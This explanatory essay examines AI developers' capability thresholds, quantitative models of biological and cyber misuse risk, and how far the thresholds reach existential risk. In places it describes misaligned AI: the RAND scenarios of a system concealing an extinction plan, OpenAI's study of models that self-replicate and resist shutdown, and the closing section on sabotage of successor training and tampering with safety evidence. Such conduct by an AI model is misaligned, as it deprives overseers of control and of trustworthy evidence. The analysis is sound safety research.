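# What AI capability thresholds can and cannot tell us about existential risk

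## What is a capability threshold, and what happens when a model reaches one?

A capability threshold is a specified level of AI ability at which the developer has said it will strengthen its safeguards or justify again its decision to continue. Developers set these thresholds in scaling policies, also called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable general-purpose models, each publish one. All three policies cover help with biological and chemical weapons, as well as AI systems that speed up or take over the work of building better AI.

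People who worry about existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential) are interested in capability thresholds because they seem to offer a warning. Whether a threshold can work as a warning depends first on what developers have promised to do when a model reaches it.

### The if-then commitment

A developer writing safety rules in 2023 had to write them for models that nobody had built yet. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, described this as an attempt to handle risks that are absent at the time of writing but could emerge rapidly. Its policy used conditional commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place." The developer has to put a safeguard in place only once the matching danger has become possible, but it makes the commitment early, before a product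 launch is at stake.

Holden Karnofsky explained the reasoning behind these if-then commitments in two 2024 papers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. His main example is a model that could walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and very few of those want to. An expert willing to coach an amateur through each step and each failure would remove that obstacle, and a chatbot with the expert's knowledge could coach any number of amateurs at once. If a model can do this, its developer must make sure that ordinary users can't easily get the coaching from it. The developer must also make sure that thieves can't easily get its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its refusals. A developer that can't yet do both holds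 the model back until it can. Karnofsky also saw a political advantage in these commitments, because people who expect such a model next year and people who think it is decades away can agree to the same one.

The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has almost the same if-then form. The "if" is a system that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon of catastrophic potential and use it. The "then" is a set of protections that Anthropic already runs, including classifiers (smaller models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs), vetting for trusted users whose work needs an exemption, bounties for anyone who finds a way round the defences, and security controls on the company's own systems.

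Applying a threshold rule requires someone to decide whether the model has the ability and whether the safeguards are good enough. In 2023, most of the attention went to writing the rules rather than to how those decisions would be made.

### Where the policies came from

Anthropic's first policy took effect on September 19, 2023, according to the company's list of versions. The same month, METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals, published a general proposal for such policies. METR suggested that developers state what level of capability they could handle safely with their current protections, and at what point they would have to stop deploying or scaling up until those protections improved.

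Anthropic organised its version around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous microbes. It defined the lower levels in detail but left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed in that first policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. It has since narrowed that commitment considerably.

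OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded models from low to critical in four categories of risk. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which turned a practice that a handful of organisations had invented into something governments expected of the industry. Each company agreed to publish a framework with thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below them.

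In a 2026 account, Anthropic recalled hoping that the policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that rivals would copy it. It also hoped to use the crossing of a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act. It expected to need their help at the higher thresholds, because it doubted that one company could defend a model against a major state's intelligence service. So from early on, the thresholds were also meant to signal publicly that the situation had changed.

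### The thresholds and what they trigger

The table lists the three developers' thresholds and the version each row follows. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its framework, so its rows describe the April 2025 version. In early November 2026, UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported, citing TechCrunch, that Anthropic was also considering a further revision, meant to keep humans in control of developing its most advanced models.

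| Policy | Threshold | What reaching it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons: significant help to people with basic technical training | The existing ASL-3 protections, or stronger ones |
| | Novel chemical or biological weapons: the model stands in for scarce world-class experts | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses; warnings and policy advice to governments |
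| | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings: AI with enough access and ability to commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | A public account of the models' capabilities and tendencies, the monitoring in place and the level of risk |
| | Automated R&D: AI replaces the company's researchers or dramatically speeds up AI progress | Ambitious security research, logging and analysis of critical AI development, systematic alignment tests, stronger internal attack-testing, externally reviewed reports |
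| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement: the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before deployment |
| | Critical, in the same three categories: the model could open unprecedented routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Critical capability levels for misuse: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | A recommended level of security for the weights; review of a safety case before external release |
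| | Critical capability levels for AI research: the model accelerates or automates it | The same, with a safety case also before large-scale internal use |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The columns differ most visibly on cybersecurity, where OpenAI and Google DeepMind have specific thresholds and Anthropic has none among its four. The same model could therefore reach a threshold under one company's policy but not under another's.

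Anthropic's two weapons thresholds differ in who receives the help and what they could build with it. For novel weapons, Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of leading doctoral programmes. A model reaches the threshold if such a team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit, and could design and release a weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic measures the help against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so other strong models released since then do not reduce the measured help.

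The threshold for misaligned systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, is different because it covers how heavily people rely on a system and how much it can access, as well as what it can do. Anthropic therefore titles the column "Capability or usage threshold". A company could push a model past this threshold by giving it wider access to the company's internal systems, without changing the model.

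Automated R&D has the most exact definition of the four, and there are two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as two years' worth of baseline progress in one. Its own illustration uses effective compute, that is, training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in a single year. (Doubling the output of researchers is a weaker condition, since twice the input need not yield twice the progress.)

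The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for much of the speed-up. It must also seem likely that progress would accelerate further if the trend continued. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects such a doubling.

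### What follows from a crossing

Older policies could be read as making the response to a threshold automatic. For each threshold, Anthropic's current policy lists what the company plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are much more demanding. For automated R&D, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the developer's own chief executive could not misuse it either. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay its work until it can meet these recommendations, but only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no rival is close behind.

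Anthropic binds itself mainly to explaining its decisions. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must discuss whether it believes it has crossed each threshold, whether its protections match the recommendations, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Staff experts draft the report. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the claim that rivals' systems pose much of the danger anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report.

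*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10, 2026 amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company said it had determined that it had met the highest threshold, automated R&D. Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* relayed the same news from Gizmodo. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, dated November 9, Anthropic judged, with stated uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the definition allows a company to meet the threshold based on a forecast.

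Much of what the threshold calls for was under way by then. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had launched its experimental security projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on October 6 the company completed a goal of finding weaknesses in its own safeguards at least as well as outside bounty hunters do. That goal covered only the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, though, while the policy refers to deployment safeguards in general. According to Zinner, Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

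The policy's wording leaves unclear when the requirement for an outside review takes effect. The policy requires one when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, and a model counts as highly capable when Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated R&D threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that it had met this threshold, but it based that conclusion on future models. Read literally, the policy might not require a review until a report covers one of those models. In any case, METR had already reviewed the relevant section of the August report with access to the unredacted text.

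### Why a level does not measure danger

Anthropic's first policy used a single label for both models and safeguards, so people could speak of an ASL-2 model as well as ASL-2 safeguards. In the biosafety system, a biosafety level describes a laboratory's doors, air handling and procedures, while microbes are classified separately by risk group. Anthropic's shared label is the reason news reports and even specialists sometimes use "ASL-3" as if it were a reading on a scale, like a hurricane category.

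Anthropic ended the double use of "ASL" in October 2024. Since version 2.0 of the policy, the term has meant a group of safeguards, and Anthropic has used capability thresholds to describe models. By version 2.2, of May 2025, it was defining the levels as sets of technical and operational measures, divided into deployment standards and security standards. If a model runs under ASL-3, we therefore know which safeguards its developer applies, but not whether the model has crossed a threshold, because the developer may have been unable to tell. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its models clearly approached a threshold without clearly passing it, and that it applied the stricter safeguards to them as a precaution.

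The label also stays the same as models become more capable, so it doesn't measure how much the danger has grown. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. In version 3.4, the same protections are the baseline for both weapons thresholds, one about science graduates and the other about well-funded teams designing new pathogens, with wider coverage for the second.

A further weakness of numbered levels was that they grouped together dangerous abilities in biology, autonomy and research, which can arrive at different times. Anthropic had originally promised to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. In March 2025 it withdrew the promise, noting that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model can become a competent guide to virology well before it can run a research project, or the other way round, and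 the two dangers call for different defences. According to the policy's changelog for version 2.2, Anthropic worried mainly, in the case of weapons, about large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, most likely through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. For automated research, it worried about AI systems committing sabotage inside the company, where theft of the weights hardly matters. A filter on the public chatbot greatly reduces the weapons risk but does almost nothing to prevent sabotage inside the company.

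In the same March revision, Anthropic therefore committed to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. It uses the ASL labels only for protections it already has in place.

### The laws that require such policies

Scaling policies began as voluntary documents, and governments have since written the practice into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers can show that they comply by signing the voluntary Code of Practice, which commits them to writing a safety and security framework. GovAI describes the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for all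 three regimes, and developers still choose most of the thresholds themselves. A developer's compliance documents can be separate from its scaling policy. Anthropic, for example, meets these requirements through other documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework, and its scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, instead of using the statutory definition.

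## What turns a capability into a risk?

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so it also depends on who might misuse the model and what obstacles they face. A developer can learn about the model's abilities by testing it, but to assess the risk it also needs facts about terrorists, DNA suppliers and public health services, which it can't get from testing the model.

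### The chain from ability to harm

For an AI model to contribute to an attack with an engineered virus, someone has to want to carry out the attack, have access to a capable model, and get past the refusals and filters around it. The model's advice then has to improve the attacker's chances, an effect researchers call uplift. The attacker still has to do the physical work without getting caught. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), which proposes a way to estimate casualties from such attacks, divides a lone attacker's path into research, procurement, building and deployment. After a release, vaccines and quarantines affect how many people die.

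An attacker needs every one of these links, so the probabilities multiply. If an analyst is wrong by a factor of ten about one of them, the overall risk estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, however carefully the developer measured the model.

The number of people who want to cause such harm is especially hard to estimate. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of GovAI gives the poison ricin as an example. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving ricin this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over thirty times the public figure. The public count can miss people because police do not have to report every plot they stop and some would-be attackers give up.

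Experts also disagree about the obstacles that remain after a model gives advice. Many assessments count tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people learn in a laboratory and can't easily get from text, as one such obstacle. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that relying on it creates a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. If they are right, a given amount of help from a model is more dangerous than those assessments suggest.

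### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack. Model A exceeds its developer's capability threshold, so the developer adds safeguards, and only 2% of the attackers get past them. Access to the model raises their chance of success by 10 percentage points. Model A therefore adds 20 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.04 successful attacks a year, or one every 25 years.

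Model B lies below the threshold, and its developer publishes the weights. All 20 attackers can use it, but it raises each one's chance of success by only half a percentage point. It adds 20 × 1 × 0.005 = 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years, which makes it two and a half times as risky as the more capable model.

The table changes one factor at a time and leaves the others as they were.

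| Change | Extra successes a year, model A | Extra successes a year, model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Attackers rise from 20 to 30 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| A jailbreak spreads, and 10% get past model A's safeguards | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Thieves publish model A's weights | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| Each model's uplift doubles | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| DNA suppliers' screening stops four in five otherwise successful attacks | 0.008 | 0.02 |

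Model A's low risk depends almost entirely on its safeguards. If thieves publish its weights, the risk rises fiftyfold, even though the model's abilities stay the same. Screening by DNA suppliers cuts the risk from both models by 80% without any action by either developer.

The example counts attacks but ignores their size. If each attack that model A makes possible kills, on average, more than two and a half times as many people as each of model B's, expected deaths are higher for model A. This is why thresholds focus on severe harms.

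The example also treats the factors as independent, but more people might attempt an attack if a model is more useful. If model A's reputation raised its number of attackers to 60 while model B still had 20, A would then add 0.12 successes a year, more than B.

### Estimates for biological attacks

Righetti built a chain of this kind with real estimates. He considered only individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. His six factors are:

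- how many people there are with a given level of training
- what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory
- what share would get past the practical obstacles, including the police
- how many would try in a given year
- how likely a release is to "take off", meaning that it kills at least 10,000 people
- how many people would die if it did

He then asked what would change if AI systems crossed two hypothetical thresholds. They would cross the first if a controlled trial showed that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can produce an influenza virus within three months. They would cross the second if graduates using AI wrote attack plans that a panel of judges rated as satisfactory.

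If both thresholds are crossed and no new safeguards are added, Righetti estimates that the number of people able to carry out the work would rise from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The risk grows sevenfold while the number of capable people grows elevenfold, because most of the newcomers are graduates or people with less training, and Righetti assumes they are much less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with laboratory doctorates. He assumes 0.3 attempts per million people a year for those biologists and 0.03 for science graduates, with the graduates' rate doubling to 0.06 once AI makes success more likely.

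Changing one factor at a time had modest effects. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% left the median below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising only their willingness to try, to one person per million, left it below 33,000. Raising both took it above 100,000. So an assessment that measures laboratory help and holds intent fixed could badly underestimate the danger.

Righetti's ranges are very wide. After the thresholds are crossed, his 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic runs from 0.15% to 12.75%. The bottom of that range equals his central estimate for a world where AI hasn't crossed them. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their broad agreement with Righetti is weak confirmation, because they had read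 a draft of his reasoning first. The spread of their answers is more informative, covering about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for expected deaths.

A larger survey shows how much safeguards could matter. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% when respondents were asked to assume that developers kept their weights closed and defended their models against jailbreaks, and that the law made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures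 would remove about nine tenths of the added risk without changing the model's capability. These are opinions about a hypothetical case, and no one has tested whether the measures would work that well.

### Estimates for cyberattacks

Cybercrime is common, so researchers have more data to start from. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Most of the core team works at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. They criticise capability thresholds because a developer that never measures risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are enough.

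For each kind of attack, the researchers first estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success, assuming little or no use of AI. They then asked how each value would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. They then used a computer to draw many random combinations from the estimated ranges and calculate a distribution of yearly losses.

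In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased expected losses. The largest proportional increase was for amateur phishing. Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues explain the decrease partly by the way unreliable tools hinder skilled attackers, and partly by their method, since the simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges than the starting estimates had.

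The choice of experts also had a large effect. For the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their estimates also omit two important factors, because they assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and left out new defences. An earlier pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), found a small effect. Its experts, who also disagreed widely, raised one probability in a cyber risk model from 25% to between 30% and 35% when attackers had the language models of the time.

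In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) included access in their risk calculation. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, with and without a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026. They then multiplied the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through an API (the interface through which other software uses a model) and less than 1 for restricted access, and it can be more than 1 for open weights.

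On the researchers' central figures, public access would add about $67 billion a year in harm, and a developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. The low end of the cybercrime range would still give about $13 billion a year under public access. The numbers for release conditions are the researchers' own illustrative guesses, so the 1.5% is best read as an indication of how far safeguards would have to restrict access.

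They applied the same structure to biology and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any numerical limit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents a method intended to cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI, but it reports an extensive application only in cybersecurity.

### Should the limit be on risk or on capability?

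A developer could set its limits directly on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how other industries do this. A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. Under American aviation rules, for instance, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk threshold for AI might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

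If the limit were set on risk itself, a developer could measure biology and cybersecurity risks in the same unit and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. It would also have to decide what risk is acceptable before it has a finished model and an incentive to call the risk acceptable. But nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. A hard limit would also tempt companies to produce low estimates, which would be hard to challenge because of the uncertainty.

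Koessler and colleagues advise developers to set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Until risk estimates improve, they want the estimates to inform these choices but not determine them.

Setting a risk threshold means deciding how much danger to accept in return for AI's benefits. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to make that decision. Existing rules contain no agreed number to copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly chance regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

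That disagreement may matter less than it seems, at least for biology. British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a one in 10,000 yearly chance of such an accident as unacceptable, which is lenient compared with the Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations. Righetti's central estimate of the increase from AI, 0.9 percentage points a year, is 90 times that. The comparison is rough, since the British rules cover one industry and his estimate covers the whole world. But if his estimate is even roughly right, his scenario without safeguards would exceed any of these limits, so the dispute is mostly about the estimate.

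Existing laws and policies have taken this step only in part. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by its severity (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) but gives no numerical probability. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is worded much like a risk threshold but gives no figure. OpenAI's cyber threshold describes what the model can do, so the same model could meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's, as Anterola and colleagues point out.

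The second step, from a risk threshold to a capability threshold, runs into the problem shown in the worked example. Suppose a regulator allows 0.05 extra successful attacks a year. If safeguards stop all but 2% of the 20 attackers, a model may raise their chance of success by up to 12.5 percentage points. If the weights are open, the limit is 0.25 percentage points. The same risk threshold produces two capability thresholds that differ by a factor of fifty, so a developer that writes down only one has made an unstated assumption about who can access the model.

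Researchers have found it hard to base capability thresholds on risk estimates. Anterola and colleagues place their lowest cyber threshold at the point where a model can sometimes complete a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network within a fixed computing budget. They chose that point because no model before 2026 had completed the intrusion. Their risk model helps explain why the ability is worrying, but they write that the threshold would stand even if their harm figures changed.

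The third step, deciding mainly by capability, is better supported by evidence. Righetti's reviewers became far less certain as they moved from the number of capable people to the number of deaths, so a developer that decides early in the chain avoids the widest uncertainty. The uncertainty remains, though, because whoever chose the threshold had to guess at the rest of the chain. A developer that doesn't record those guesses can't tell when they go out of date.

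Capability thresholds can be set too strictly or too leniently. Koessler and colleagues observed that developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. They suggest that developers also compare their risk estimates directly with the risk threshold, in case a capability threshold was badly placed or has become outdated.

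### When the rest of the world changes

A capability threshold can become outdated without any change in the AI model. Attackers may share a new jailbreak, or governments may require DNA suppliers to screen orders. Attackers and defenders also adopt AI at different speeds. Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their models partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster.

A model's risk also depends on whether it is measured against rival models. Its absolute risk is the whole risk it poses, and its marginal risk is the part it adds to what other available systems already pose. In the worked example, suppose a rival publishes an open model that raises every attacker's chance of success by 8 percentage points. Model A, at 10 points, now offers only 2 points more than attackers can get elsewhere. Its marginal risk falls to a fifth of its earlier level, from 0.04 to 20 × 0.02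 × 0.02 = 0.008 extra successes a year, even though the total added by AI rises to about 1.6 a year.

For harms that already exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues think a risk threshold should usually refer to the increase in risk that AI causes. They would measure this increase in absolute amounts, such as the number of deaths, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. A new harm, such as an AI system escaping human control, has no earlier level to subtract.

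Measuring the increase still requires a baseline, which could be a world without AI or one with today's systems, with or without the developer's own. Anthropic uses a fixed 2023 baseline for novel weapons. If the baseline instead moves as new models reach the market, small increases can add up. For example, ten open models in a row might each raise attackers' chance of success by half a percentage point over the one before. Each would add only 0.1 successful attacks a year compared with its predecessor, but together they would add one a year.

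Including systems that rivals are expected to release makes this worse. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly, partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

### Why developers still watch capabilities

Still, a developer can readily test its model, but it can't count the people who want to start an epidemic. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A rule that depended on the full risk calculation would require a developer to use information it doesn't have. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly explains that developers rely on studies of uplift for biological and other mass-casualty weapons because reliable risk estimates for such rare events are lacking.

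Much of the harm also requires capability. A model that gives attackers no help adds nothing to the harm they do, however many of them use it and however weak its safeguards are. This is a sound reason to let weak models through without a full risk assessment, provided that tests really show the ability is missing, which is hard to establish.

The argument doesn't apply to every model below a threshold, because the thresholds are set well above zero capability. Model B gave a little help to everyone and so did more harm than model A. Phishing is a similar real case. It showed the largest proportional increase in Murray and colleagues' models, and a model can write a convincing email long before it can break into a well-defended network. A developer may reasonably reply that its thresholds are for catastrophes and phishing mostly causes smaller losses. The developer would then be defending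 the threshold as a guard against extreme events, while conceding that a model below it can still add considerably to the total harm.

An attacker can also combine tools. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reports that experts dispute how much chatbots alone help with biological weapons, and finds the risk clearer when someone uses them with specialised biological software. A developer that tests only its chatbot could correctly find it below a threshold that the chatbot and the software together exceed.

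## Do the thresholds reach existential risk?

Lawmakers, AI developers and philosophers all write about catastrophe, but they mean harms of vastly different sizes. A model could cross a threshold meant for one kind of catastrophe while posing no real risk of another.

### How large is a catastrophe?

California's SB 53 sets the lowest threshold of harm, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework after one of its models neared a critical cybersecurity threshold, so this definition may change. OpenAI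 has a separate document for Californian and European law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" to mean existential threats and similarly extreme harms, but gives no number. The closest its thresholds come to a number is a comparison with COVID-19 in the threshold for novel weapons. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

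Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord says this could happen through extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, or a dystopia they never escape.

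The table compares the definitions by deaths alone. It assumes a world population of 8 billion and takes OpenAI's "thousands" to be 5,000. It also includes a middle level from Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who wrote in 2008 that 10 million deaths would count as a global catastrophe and 10,000 would not.

| Source | Deaths | How many times larger extinction would be |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 50 (serious injuries also count) | 160 million |
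| OpenAI, severe harm | 5,000 (grave injuries also count) | 1.6 million |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, global catastrophe | 10 million | 800 |
| Anthropic, comparison with COVID-19 | 15 million | about 530 |

The number of deaths alone is a poor guide to whether a catastrophe is existential. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the wars was much greater, because survivors could rebuild and human history might continue for a very long time. Bostrom and Ord reason similarly. They call a catastrophe existential if humanity can never recover from it, so a permanent dystopia qualifies even if it kills nobody.

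A threshold defined by a minimum level of harm also covers all greater harms, so extinction would easily meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, explicitly included existential risk in its definition of catastrophic risk, but the company's 2025 definition of severe harm does not mention it. When a model reaches such a threshold, we learn that harm of at least the minimum size has become plausible, but not whether the worst case is 5,000 deaths or 8 billion. OpenAI's upper thresholds are somewhat more informative. Its Critical level in biology, for example, concerns new pathogens that could kill millions of people and against which society would have few defences.

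### Misuse and extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American policy research organisation, studied what separates mass death from extinction. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They then tried to refute it with three scenarios: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate.

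Vermeer explained the results in *Scientific American*. Some people would probably survive even if an AI system launched every nuclear warhead. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to re-establish the species. The researchers thought someone could design a combination of pathogens with close to 100% lethality, but the attacker would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary carbon emissions would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, although a few hundred million tonnes of much more potent greenhouse gases could. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* gives Vermeer's overall view as "not impossible" but highly unlikely, with pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change.

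In all three scenarios, the AI system would also need the goal of causing extinction and control of the relevant physical systems, such as missile launch controls or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help while hiding its plan from everyone else. It would also have to keep running without people to maintain it, so that it could hunt down the last survivors after society had collapsed. Devastation short of extinction requires less. According to The Sociable's summary of the RAND report, it requires a system that someone has programmed to cause devastation, with enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

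A model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons could help a well-funded team cause something like COVID-19 or worse. To cause extinction, the team would still need a weapon with near-total lethality and a way to reach isolated survivors. So this threshold marks roughly where AI-assisted mass death becomes possible, which is well short of extinction.

The policies cover RAND's other conditions only partly. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to the hacking of military and industrial systems, and Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI also studies whether a model could survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources. It treats this as a "research category", meaning it considers the threat too poorly understood for a threshold.

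RAND's findings are less reassuring on Ord's definition, because RAND studied only extinction. A pandemic that left 800,000 survivors might still end civilisation for good. Nobody knows how likely the survivors would be to rebuild. The biological thresholds may therefore lie closer to existential risk than RAND's four conditions suggest.

### Loss of control

Capability tests measure only a misaligned AI system's ability to cause harm, but the danger also depends on its propensity (what it tends to do) and its opportunity. Similarly, an employee who embezzles money has to be able to do it, be willing to do it and have access to the accounts.

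Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends largely on their opportunity to do harm, so it considers how much people rely on the systems and what they can access, as well as their abilities. Systems need only a "moderate" capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge to meet it, as long as they could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the problem to arise first inside large AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence people use to judge their safety.

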